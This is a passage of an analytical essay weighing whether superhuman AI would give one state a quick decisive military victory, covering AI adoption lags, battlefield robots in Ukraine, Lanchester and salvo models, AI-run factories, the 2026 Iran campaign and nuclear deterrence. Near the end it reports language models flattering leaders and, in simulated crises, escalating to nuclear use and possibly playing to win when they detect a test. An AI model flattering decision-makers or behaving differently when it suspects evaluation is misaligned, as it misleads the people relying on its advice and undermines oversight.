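A superhuman planner could instead store up a dozen inventions and use them all on the first night, when the defender could work on only a few countermeasures at once. Commanders have held back inventions before. Britain and Germany each delayed using foil strips against radar for fear that the other would copy them. When British bombers dropped them over Hamburg in July 1943, only 12 of nearly 800 aircraft failed to return on the first night. A stockpile of such surprises might well end a war quickly. But the attacker would have to develop and build all of them in secret,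 without ever testing them against the enemy.

### How far behind the followers are

Scharre (2026) thinks rivals would soon have comparable AI. In *Losing the War of the Future*, a June essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he argues that drones and AI are eroding the United States' military advantage over its adversaries. Cheap drones are widely available, and Iran kept hitting American bases and aircraft throughout the American bombing campaign. He sees near parity in AI, with Chinese models only a few months behind the best American ones. He attributes this partly to distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

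His evidence on the gap includes an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best downloadable models were about three months behind the best overall. In December 2026 Chinese companies still made the leading downloadable models, which were still some months behind. The real lead is somewhat larger, because American laboratories hold back their strongest systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in April 2026 that the best AI hacking abilities at the time would be widely available within 12 to 18 months.

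A few months is longer than the campaigns against France or Iraq, so on the windows test alone a three-month lead might be enough. But a lead in models becomes a lead in war only after an army has built the models into its equipment and routines. The lead in the field is roughly

model lead + rival's adoption time − leader's adoption time.

If a rival gets a new AI model three months after the leader but puts it to use in nine months while the leader takes twelve, the leader has no advantage. Scharre makes the same point with aircraft carriers. Britain pioneered them, then gave control of naval aviation to its air force and fell behind Japan and the United States. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubt that the American military can soon absorb AI into drones and other physical systems. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the Army War College, warns that American "windows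 of superiority" will shrink if rivals improve their systems faster.

Scharre doesn't think states with equally good models would be equally powerful, because a state with more chips can run more copies of the same model. He therefore wants tighter controls on chip sales to China. He believes these could extend a three-month lead to 18 months, but says the gain would be temporary.

These estimates measure the gap in months, which works only while progress is steady. Biddle, whom Scharre cites, found that in land wars from 1956 to 1992 the two sides' equipment differed in age by less than three years on average, so these wars provide little evidence about much larger gaps. In the rapid intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner describes, a short delay could produce such a gap. If AI sped up military research a hundredfold, a rival three months behind would be missing 25 years of progress at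 the old rate, which is about the technological gap he sees between the two sides in the Gulf War. The leader would have those same three months to turn the designs into weapons and use them.

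## When machines supply the skill and the numbers

Sceptics usually treat AI as one more advanced weapon, and past wars suggest that weapons matter less than the skill of the people using them. But software that drives robots, or tells soldiers where to move and when to shoot, supplies skill too. If it did these things better than well-trained troops, Biddle's finding would become one of the forecasters' best arguments, because the side with the software would employ its forces better.

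### AI as force employment

Many armies never master the modern system, mainly because it is hard to coordinate thousands of soldiers who are spread out and often can't see one another. An army of machines would have much less trouble with this. Its engineers could train one program on millions of simulated attacks and copy it into every vehicle overnight. The guns and assault vehicles would share a map and a clock, so the guns could stop firing a second before the assault arrived. Robots don't panic when isolated, so the force could spread out further than soldiers can and still gather at the right moment, as long as its radios worked. It could also exploit enemy mistakes more reliably. In Biddle's simulation of 73 Easting, one uncorrected mistake was enough to doom the Iraqi defence.

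Machines can also make it easier for people to fight this way. In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) reports that officers in Ukraine's Third Army Corps say ground robots cut paperwork and gave units a shared live picture of the battle. Junior officers could then decide for themselves how to carry out the commander's intent, and units could coordinate directly without waiting for approval from above.

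If AI supplies skill, however, the armies with the worst soldiers gain the most. In 1991 the United States already had good tank crews, so software that made any crew as good as an American one would have helped Iraq far more. Software might also get round political obstacles to skill, since a ruler who fears a coup won't let captains act on their own judgement but might allow software that the ruler controls to do so. Gaps in human skill last because armies take years to train people and change their habits, whereas a rival can steal or imitate a program. A lead in machine skill might therefore be larger than any past lead in human skill but end much sooner.

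### Against different enemies

Machine skill would add little to the result against an unskilled army. The Coalition lost 240 people in the 1991 Gulf War without help from such machines. The main change would be that more states could win this way, with fewer of their own people at risk.

The forecasters' case depends on machines being skilled enough to beat a skilled human army. Biddle found that better technology brings only modest gains against such an opponent. But if the machines fight much better than the humans, the human army is the less skilled side, and his finding implies an outcome closer to the 1991 Gulf War. It doesn't show how much closer. Nobody knows whether a machine could outperform the 82nd Airborne, for example, by as much as that division outperformed its neighbour in Normandy. There is probably room to improve on the best human units, since their soldiers get tired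 and see only a small part of the battle. But an attacker has to move, and moving things are easier to see than still ones, however well they move.

Two armies with similar AI would largely cancel out each other's skill, so the outcome would depend more on numbers, terrain and luck. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) gave a similar explanation for why drones had given neither Russia nor Ukraine a decisive advantage. Each side quickly copied the other's inventions, partly because many of the parts were commercial.

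### What battlefield robots can do so far

To supply skill on land, AI needs robots that can take and hold ground. Ukraine's ground robots carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Few were attacks. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, Bidochko puts supply and evacuation at about 95 percent of tasks and combat at 2 percent. Many robots don't come back. When one soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, his comrades lost six robots trying to reach him before the seventh brought him out.

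Some robots do fight. *Not 300 but almost* (Amir, 2026) reports that one armed robot held a position for 45 days, working two days at a time. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that, north of the town of Dobropillya, operators used two armed ground robots and three aerial drones to kill five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind the lines.

The best test of robots in a larger attack is Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive near the town of Lyman. In *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power*, the journalist David Axe (2026) writes that between March and October an outnumbered Ukrainian corps pushed two Russian field armies back across the Zherebets river, gaining about 88 square kilometres (34 square miles). Revishvili (2026), drawing on the Ukrainian commanders in *Ukraine’s Biggest Military Success of 2026*, puts the gain at 277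 square kilometres.

Robots went in ahead of the infantry to break into Russian positions and disrupt the defence (The Cipher Brief, *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield*, 2026). They cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers still had to ride in on armoured vehicles and hold the ground (Axe, *Armored assaults aren’t dead*, 2026). Unlike the Ukrainian units that failed in 2023, Ukraine’s 3rd Army Corps advanced a kilometre at a time under the cover of drones and aircraft (Axe, *Ukraine’s 3rd Army Corps took the lessons of the failed 2023 counteroffensive*, 2026). Biddle would expect that difference to matter, so Vivaldi is evidence for the value of good force employment as well as robots.

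In November, Ukraine attacked near Lyman without infantry, using 28 remotely controlled vehicles armed with grenade launchers, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026). Russian drones defeated them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, expects the defeat to make little difference, since Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack could succeed. Ryan (2026), in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, calls the present machines the first generation. That seems fair, since Ukraine's attack with dozens of ground robots and drones near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 was still an experiment.

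The robots also need links that survive jamming, because people still steer most of them. Ukrainian robots now rely heavily on Starlink satellite terminals, which are harder to jam than ordinary radios. Starlink blocked Russia's military use of its terminals in February 2026, but Noone reports that Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to jam the service. Because the tactics still come mostly from human operators, Ukraine's experience is weaker evidence that AI can supply force employment.

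An autonomous robot would need no link. Autonomy already partly works in the air. By spring 2025 a Ukrainian drone called Bumblebee, which can carry out the last part of an attack by itself, had completed more than 1,000 combat flights, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*. Autonomy is harder on the ground because even the latest machine vision has trouble with the churned-up earth between the two armies. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher whom Noone interviewed, expects Ukrainian engineers to solve the problem eventually.

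Reliability is the least certain condition. After American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, the US military in effect took the system offline for the rest of the invasion, CNAS (2026) notes. An army may get no benefit from a capable machine if its commanders stop trusting it. Robots that all run the same program could also have the same blind spot, as the superhuman Go programs did. An enemy would be able to practise on robots that broke down and were left behind. Russian engineers have already examined captured Bumblebees.

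### How numbers trade against quality

Once both sides have competent machines, the number each can afford matters more. Burdette and six RAND colleagues analysed this in their study of AI and war using the Lanchester square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War.

Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of units on each side, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one unit of each side destroys enemy units. Every unit can see and shoot at the enemy, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

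d*A*/d*t* = −*b* × *B*

d*B*/d*t* = −*a* × *A*

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives *a* × *A* × d*A* = *b* × *B* × d*B*. Integrating shows that *a* × *A*² − *b* × *B*² stays the same throughout the battle, so side A wins if *a* × *A*² is larger than *b* × *B*² at the start. Doubling a side's numbers helps as much as quadrupling its quality, because a larger force both shoots more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

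In the RAND example, which ScienceBlog describes, 300 advanced autonomous fighters meet 950 simpler drones. At equal numbers, the fighters would destroy nine drones for every fighter lost. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500. The drones win with about 304 left, which is the square root of the difference. The table gives the results for other numbers of drones.

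| Simpler drones | Winner | Winner's aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | Advanced fighters | 189 |
| 850 | Advanced fighters | 99 |
| 900 | Neither | 0 |
| 950 | Simpler drones | 304 |
| 1,200 | Simpler drones | 794 |

The drones win, losing 646 to destroy 300 fighters. Outnumbered by more than three to one, the fighters start at fewer than three kills for each loss, well short of nine, and the ratio gets worse as they lose aircraft.

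If better AI doubled the quality of each fighter, from nine to eighteen times that of a drone, matching 300 fighters would take about 1,273 drones instead of 900. That is about 1.4 times as many, or the square root of two. Doubling a side's numbers helps it as much as making each of its units four times as good.

The ninefold edge is about the advantage in lethality that Germany's Me 262 jet had over the American P-51 in 1945. The RAND team thinks this is probably about as large as a quality advantage can get against a sophisticated opponent. Forecasters have no reason to accept that limit for superintelligence. In the simulated refight of 73 Easting, the Americans destroyed 86 vehicles and lost two, but the army they faced was far from sophisticated.

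Cost strengthens the case for numbers. The RAND researchers estimate that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58. If the same ratio applied to the 950 drones and the 300 fighters, the drones would cost as much as about 202 fighters, so the winning side would also spend a third less. With equal budgets, the expensive aircraft would need to be 22 times as good (4.7²) to match the drones. Prices tend to rise, however. CSIS's *Updating Augustine’s Law* describes autonomous aircraft as potentially more affordable than crewed fighters but cites the US Air Force's Low-Cost Attritable Aircraft programme, which produced the XQ-58, as a warning.

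### Where the square law fails

The equations describe two isolated forces with no reinforcements. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) lists weather, errors of judgement, equipment failures and luck among the things they leave out. The equations also assume that every unit can find and shoot at a target. When troops fire blindly into an area, or when only a few can reach the enemy at a time, a different rule applies, and strength grows only in proportion to numbers. The 300 fighters would then have a strength of 9 × 300 = 2,700 against the drones' 950, and would win with about 194 left. The RAND result therefore depends on the drones finding the fighters, which may be difficult if the fighters are stealthy.

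Drones and missiles don't fit the square law well either. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that it suits weapons that fire continuously, such as tanks and artillery, whereas drones arrive in salvos that a defender can shoot down. He prefers the salvo model of Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain. In its simplest form,

ships lost = (missiles that would hit − missiles shot down) ÷ hits needed to sink a ship.

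Suppose ten warships can each shoot down four missiles and take two hits before sinking. Ten small boats firing four accurate missiles each do no damage. Twenty boats get 40 missiles through, twice the number needed to sink all ten warships. Numbers matter a great deal in this model, but so does shooting first, and a modest improvement in the defences can turn a heavy defeat into a draw. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) found a similar threshold in simulated fights between swarms. When the defenders' weapon range fell below a critical distance, the attacking swarm became as effective as one 10 to 100 times its size. The result holds for one scenario, but it shows that a small difference in quality can sometimes outweigh a large difference in numbers.

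The square law also fits real battles poorly. It seemed to fit closely in an early test on Iwo Jima, but that test had daily figures only for the Americans. In 2004, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted several versions to daily data from Kursk and the Ardennes, and found that none fitted particularly well or consistently better than the others. The square law implies that the larger force should suffer fewer losses for each enemy it destroys, but troop numbers had no significant effect on the loss ratio in Biddle and Long's battles. Armies spend much of their time hidden from each other, and only a fraction of the troops can shoot at any moment.

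Lanchester used his equations to argue for clever planning. If two equal forces of 1,000 meet, but one catches the other in two separate halves, it destroys the first 500 with 866 of its own left, then the second 500 with 707 left. Splitting the enemy in two has the same effect as doubling the quality of every unit, and splitting it in three the same effect as tripling it. A superhuman planner might be very good at arranging such fights, but a competent enemy will try to stay within reach of its own reserves. If it succeeds, the planner can only make each unit more effective. A state would then gain more by doubling its output of machines than by doubling their skill, so production could matter more than planning.

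### What AI-run factories could produce

Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build drones by the billion. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine the economics more fully in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that fully automated factories could then copy themselves about once a year using today's physical technology.

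If output doubles every year, a country with a one-year lead makes twice as many machines as an otherwise equal rival, which gives it four times the strength under the square law. A three-month lead gives it only 1.2 times as many machines and 1.4 times the strength. China starts with well over one and a half times America's manufacturing output, so a one-year American lead would do little more than offset that advantage. A lead of three or four years would be very hard to overcome.

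Ukraine has shown how fast production of simple weapons can grow. Its output of small drones rose about 900-fold between 2022 and 2025, without AI-run factories. But its drone makers relied heavily on parts from a huge consumer electronics industry, most of it in China. A US effort on the same scale would need its own sources of motors, magnets and batteries, or China's permission to buy them.

Shell production has been much slower. Davis puts American output of 155-millimetre artillery shells at 50,000 a month, while a single Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000 drones a month. The United States had been trying to reach 100,000 shells a month since soon after Russia's invasion. It had money and an urgent reason, but it was short of explosives, machine tools and finished factories. AI could design a plant and schedule the work faster, but production would still have to wait for the machine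 tools.

A rough calculation suggests that explosives would run short before batteries. A billion small drones, each carrying a kilogram of explosive, would need a million tonnes of it. America's current shell production uses roughly 6,500 tonnes a year, at about 11 kilograms a shell, so the drones would need as much explosive as about 150 years of shell production. Mining companies use millions of tonnes of cheaper explosives every year, and some of those might work instead. Batteries would be easier to supply, since the drones would need perhaps a tenth of the world's annual output, but Chinese companies make most of the world's batteries.

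Power is a harder limit for factories that copy themselves. If they doubled every year, the power stations and mines supplying them would eventually have to double every year too. China's electricity use has grown by about 5 to 7 percent a year, which is fast for such a large economy.

A short war leaves little time to build more weapons. Robot Today's *FUTURE WARFARE* reports that the YFQ-44A, an autonomous American combat aircraft, took 556 days from contract to first flight. That is quick for a fighter but longer than most of the campaigns forecasters have in mind, so a state would have to build up its numbers before the war began. New factories are hard to hide, and a rival that saw them going up would have time to build its own or attack them. Peter Layton of Griffith University in Australia cites RAND research suggesting that a long war would favour China, because American industry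 couldn't quickly replace US losses and the US technological lead would shrink as the fighting went on.

### Why armies fail to use what they own

A military that has the best machines still has to reorganise around them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the American and Japanese navies, which both had excellent aircraft carriers and aircraft. In its account, the US Navy gained a decisive advantage by working out better ways to organise and use them. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-range assessments for four decades, thought that technology makes a military revolution possible but that "the revolution itself takes place only when new concepts of operation develop".

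People disagree about who will do this best with AI. The RAND team expects the organisational work to be as hard as the technical work, and warns the Pentagon against adding expensive features to cheap drones until they are no longer cheap. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, a separate RAND paper by Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), concludes that the Pentagon still has to become more agile and innovative. Chinese military writers also regard integration as the key to what they call intelligentized warfare, according to *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026).

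*Constraint Breeds Lethality* attributes the American gap to institutions. Western programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment, partly because officials fix requirements at the start. Russia's Lancet, an attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000, has improved much faster because its makers respond within weeks to weaknesses that operators report. The article probably overstates poverty as a cause, since Russia has also had a war to learn from. It also relies on Russia's own figure for the Lancet's success rate. But the difference in development speed is large, and better AI models wouldn't remove it.

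AI could remove some of the obstacles. It can write software that connects incompatible systems, draft manuals, and simulate an opponent for officers to practise against at any time. A state can also set up new robot units, as Ukraine has done, without first retraining its armoured brigades. If the machines can already fight well on their own, these units need fewer trained people and have fewer habits to change.

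It is much less clear that AI would help with the decisions armies find hardest, such as cancelling a fighter programme that supports thousands of jobs or telling tank officers that their branch will shrink. A very capable adviser could make a better case for these choices, but the people who lose from them would have capable advisers too. Ukraine made such changes quickly because it was fighting for survival, and *Constraint Breeds Lethality* doubts that any country could reproduce those conditions in peacetime. A government that led in AI but was at peace might well reorganise its forces more slowly than a rival that had slightly worse models but had recently fought a war.

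## From destroyed targets to victory

An army that wins nearly every fight still has to get its enemy to stop fighting, and the enemy's government decides whether to stop unless the winner is willing to occupy the country. About 140 American troops died in the invasion of Iraq up to the start of May 2003. More than 4,000 died there over the next eight years, most of them killed by insurgents who hadn't accepted the result.

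A losing government has reason to keep fighting while

*p* × *G* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that holding out will bring better terms, *G* is how much better they would be, and *C* is what the country will lose in the meantime. Only future losses count, because making peace doesn't bring back a bombed factory. Past destruction can still shorten a war by lowering *p*, if it leaves the loser unable to resist. Otherwise the attacker has to rely on the threat of more. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the expectation of further violence does more to make an enemy give way than the damage already done. On that view, an attacker that runs through its best targets in a month has also used up much of its leverage.

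The losing side can also hurt the attacker elsewhere or adopt new aims as the war goes on. Iran has done both since February 2026.

### What the Maven Smart System did

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces relied on Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, which is also the source of Lacey's figures on faster targeting.

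The US Air Force divides the kill chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Maven mainly speeds up the steps before engagement. It combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and older databases into one picture. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that it then identifies the top-priority targets and helps choose the weapons. An Air Force officer writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that Anthropic's Claude added a layer of reasoning. People still approved the strikes, and aircraft and missiles still had to fly to the targets.

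Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said AI had cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time to get a threat warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The faster warnings probably saved aircraft, which is a clearer benefit than a longer list of targets.

O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 targets after one month, and the Washington Institute at more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of roughly 340 to 430 a day. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the United States had never carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history, and that AI "seemingly enabled" it. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same forces would have struck without AI. Staffs had presumably prepared much of the first day's target list before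 the war, and the rate also depended on having enough aircraft and missiles.

Cooper said the campaign had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. Sources cited by Axios said he told Washington in July that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted". Faster targeting had got the campaign through its list sooner, but Iran hadn't given in. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

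### Iran after the bombing

Khamenei's son succeeded him and Iran's government kept working, whereas Pizarro had paralysed an empire by seizing its ruler. The two sides reached an interim deal in June. *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran* (Turse, 2026) described it as a return to the status quo, with the Strait of Hormuz open and no nuclear agreement. The deal lasted about a month. On 7 July three merchant ships came under attack in the strait, and American forces bombed Iran in response (ABC13 Houston, *CENTCOM launches 'powerful' airstrikes in response to Iranian attacks*, 2026). A week later the United States began blockading Iranian ports.

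Since then Iran has kept attacking ships and American forces in the region, and the United States has replied with occasional limited strikes. On 17 November American aircraft hit a missile site on Qeshm Island, beside the strait (Shahla and Judson, 2026, *U.S. Military Strikes Iranian Missile Site Near Strait of Hormuz*). So Iran had not run out of launchers when the target list was exhausted. On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the strait after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Scripps News, 2026, *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'*). This is the sort of accident Clausewitz meant by friction, though nothing in the announcement suggests that AI was involved.

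Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a page that tracks shipping, correctly described the strait in mid-October as effectively closed to normal commercial traffic, but a good deal of oil still gets out. The table combines the page's figures with those in Schuler's *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (2026) and Reuters' *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026).

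| Measure | Period | Change from before the war |
|---|---|---|
| Tankers visible to satellite tracking in the strait | Week to 11 October | −99% |
| All ships through the strait, including those hiding their position | Mid-November | About −65% |
| Crude oil through the strait | Week to 7 October | About −40% |
| Crude oil from the Gulf states by all routes | 1–25 November | −12% |
| Refined fuels from the Gulf states by all routes | 1–25 November | About −33% |

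Many ships now switch off their transponders, so satellite tracking misses them. Exporters also use naval escorts, ship-to-ship transfers, and ports outside the strait. Iran's attacks have therefore made the oil trade dangerous and expensive without stopping it. At least 18 crude tankers were attacked in November, and the International Maritime Organization has confirmed 147 damaging incidents and 26 deaths since the war began.

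Iran now also demands permits and fees from ships passing through the strait, which it didn't do before the war, so it has something new to bargain over. The war has also hurt the American government politically. President Trump said in October that he wouldn't attack before the November midterm elections, and O'Connor writes that Trump and his vice president have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's defeat. So Iran's leaders had some reason to expect better terms if they waited. Talks were under way in November, and Trump called renewed attacks "highly unlikely" if the talks made progress (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*).

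### How well the war tests the forecast

In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla sees the war as one more failure of strategic bombing, which targets an enemy's homeland rather than its troops at the front. American bombers flattened North Korea's cities, but the Korean War ended in a draw. They dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than on Nazi Germany, but the United States lost. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban held out through weeks of bombing, then fell once aircraft began supporting local fighters on the ground. Arquilla thinks AI will help with this close support much more than with bombing cities and infrastructure.

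Kosovo fits his argument least well. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days and did very little damage to the Serbian troops hidden in Kosovo, yet Slobodan Milošević withdrew them. NATO lost nobody in combat. Other pressures helped, including Russia's refusal to rescue him, but an air campaign can evidently contribute to a victory with few losses when the demand is limited. Giving up a province was easier for Milošević than giving up power would have been.

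Iran is also an imperfect example of military success without political success. The United States destroyed thousands of targets but didn't stop Iran from firing at ships, which became the most important military task. A system that could find every launcher along the coast would have left Iran with much less to bargain with. The United States fell short partly because it couldn't find hidden weapons, as in the Scud hunt of 1991, and better AI might reduce that problem.

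People chose the campaign's aims and means, and Maven found and ranked targets for it. Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* gives three reasons to doubt that language models could have done the strategic work: they lack a deep model of the world, they are poor at situations unlike their training data, and they tell leaders what they want to hear. The first two reasons have weakened now that AI systems forecast world events about as well as professionals. The third is more serious, because flattery does the most harm when a leader has already made up their mind.

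Human analysts had already made the most important prediction in this case. For decades they had expected Iran to threaten the strait, and Caitlin Talmadge analyzed how it might do so in *International Security* in 2008. If American leaders heard such warnings and went ahead, a superhuman AI adviser would have helped only if they had listened to it. It might have suggested different means, a smaller demand, or no war at all. Advice to stay out could have been very valuable, but it wouldn't have produced the quick victory that the forecasts describe.

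The war also involved no large ground invasion, so it provides little evidence about how AI would affect fighting on land. Iran has nearly four times the area of Iraq and about 90 million people, and occupying it would have been an enormous undertaking with or without AI. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that AI strongly favours major powers over smaller rivals and that the failure in Iran shows how obsolete the American military has become. This explanation fits the evidence on slow adoption, but it also means that no outcome in Iran could have counted against the paper's forecast. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Iran's strategy of using cheap drones and missiles against economic targets wasn't new, so a good planner should have allowed for it.

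The war is best read as evidence that finding and striking targets much faster is not enough to make a determined state give in. It is weaker evidence about what a superhuman strategist could do, since nobody had one.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. Reports put the number killed at about 150 to more than 170, most of them children. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard site, and The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) reports that the building had once been part of a military base.

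The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. An unreleased review reportedly blamed old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates this account, since reliance on a system can mean that people failed to check it. Arquilla also treats AI's part in the strike as settled, but Klare, writing in May, found it unclear whether AI had played any part.

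Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target or a human analyst had put it on a list before the war. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

Out-of-date records caused similar disasters before AI. During the Kosovo war, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had used old maps and databases that put the embassy at its former address. A faster campaign leaves less time to catch such errors. Arquilla calculates that at 500 targets a day, each would get less than three minutes of attention. That assumes a single reviewer, but many people worked at once, so the real time may have been much longer. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian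 harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. A program that compared every target with recent satellite images might well have detected a school that had been open for about ten years.

Besides killing people, mistakes like this strike make it harder for the attacker to keep the support of its allies and voters. Iranian diplomats have also used the American reliance on AI to argue that the war is illegal.

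### Nuclear retaliation

Iran has no nuclear weapons and has still done heavy damage for nine months. A nuclear state could do far more in an hour. A decisive military advantage over a nuclear state therefore requires a way to destroy its weapons, intercept them or prevent the order to launch.

Almost complete success isn't enough. Suppose a rival has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker has the same, independent chance of destroying each launcher. The last column adds a missile defence that stops nine out of ten launched warheads.

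| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers left on average | Chance that none is left | Chance that no warhead lands, with missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | Almost zero | 37% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

Even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher and a very good defence, the attacker would run a one-in-ten risk of losing a city. A rival can also build more launchers. With 300 instead of 100, the chance of destroying them all falls from 37 to 5 percent. China has been moving in this direction. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimates that it had about 290 warheads in 2019 and about 600 in 2025.

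The table's odds depend heavily on the assumption of independence. A trick that fools the attacker's software about one launcher may fool it about thirty, and a breakthrough that reveals every launcher may let the attacker destroy them all. The outcome is therefore probably closer to all or nothing than the table suggests, and the attacker couldn't rehearse the strike to find out which to expect.

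AI could help find mobile missiles by monitoring more sensors more often. A launcher that drives off at 60 kilometres an hour may be anywhere within 30 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If a sensor checks every five minutes, the area shrinks to less than 80. Software can process that many images, but a military still has to deploy the satellites and drones, and the rival can shoot at them, hide launchers in tunnels or run deceptions with AI of its own.

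Submarines are harder to find because radio waves and light barely penetrate seawater, so hunters mostly listen. Combining *N* independent recordings of a faint sound improves the signal relative to the noise by about √*N*. To detect a submarine ten times too quiet for one microphone, a navy would need about 100 microphones near enough to hear it. Machines could do this, and a 2020 study led by Roger Bradbury at the Australian National University concluded that the oceans would likely become transparent by the 2050s, without assuming superintelligence. But missiles now fly far enough that a submarine can stay close to home, where its own navy can destroy the hunters' drones and microphones.

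The risk of a disarming strike differs between countries. Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear deterrent and normally keeps one on patrol, so an enemy that found that boat and struck the others in port would nearly disarm it. Russia has submarines, silos, mobile launchers and bombers, and an attacker would have to solve a different problem for each.

An American Physical Society panel estimated in 2025 that stopping ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles soon after launch would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Aschenbrenner's robot factories might build that many. A defence that waits until the warheads are in space needs fewer interceptors, but a light balloon travels exactly like a warhead there, so attackers can use cheap balloons as decoys.

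The remaining possibility is that an AI might break into a rival's command network and block the launch order, without destroying any missiles. Nuclear states have prepared for something like this. Each British submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister saying what to do if the government no longer exists, and hackers can't intercept it because it is already on board. Arquilla notes that Russia still has an automated system meant to launch a retaliation after its leaders are dead.

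Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reviewed these possibilities in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) and concluded that AI was unlikely to end nuclear deterrence, because an attacker would need near-perfect success against very different systems at once. Their argument is strong for AI that improves existing sensors and weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors are concerned with superintelligence, which might combine several partial methods or find one that nobody has proposed. Sceptics can't rule that out, but they can reasonably ask the forecasters to name a method, because the rival also has years to add launchers and decoys.

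Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that a country could avoid this problem by gaining power through economic growth instead of a quick war. If its AI-run economy grew much faster than everyone else's, it might come to produce nearly all the world's output. Nuclear weapons protect a state from invasion, but a threat to use them over a rival's economic growth is much harder to believe.

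A losing state's threshold for using nuclear weapons is uncertain, and AI advisers might lower it. Arquilla reports that in the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, language models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent. He attributes this to machines' lack of moral abhorrence, though models that can detect they are in a game may also just play to win. Real governments have been far more careful. Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, did not use nuclear weapons when Ukrainian troops took part of its Kursk region in 2024.

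A state with much better AI might count on similar restraint from a nuclear rival if it sank the rival's fleet or took a disputed island, but not if it demanded the rival's surrender.
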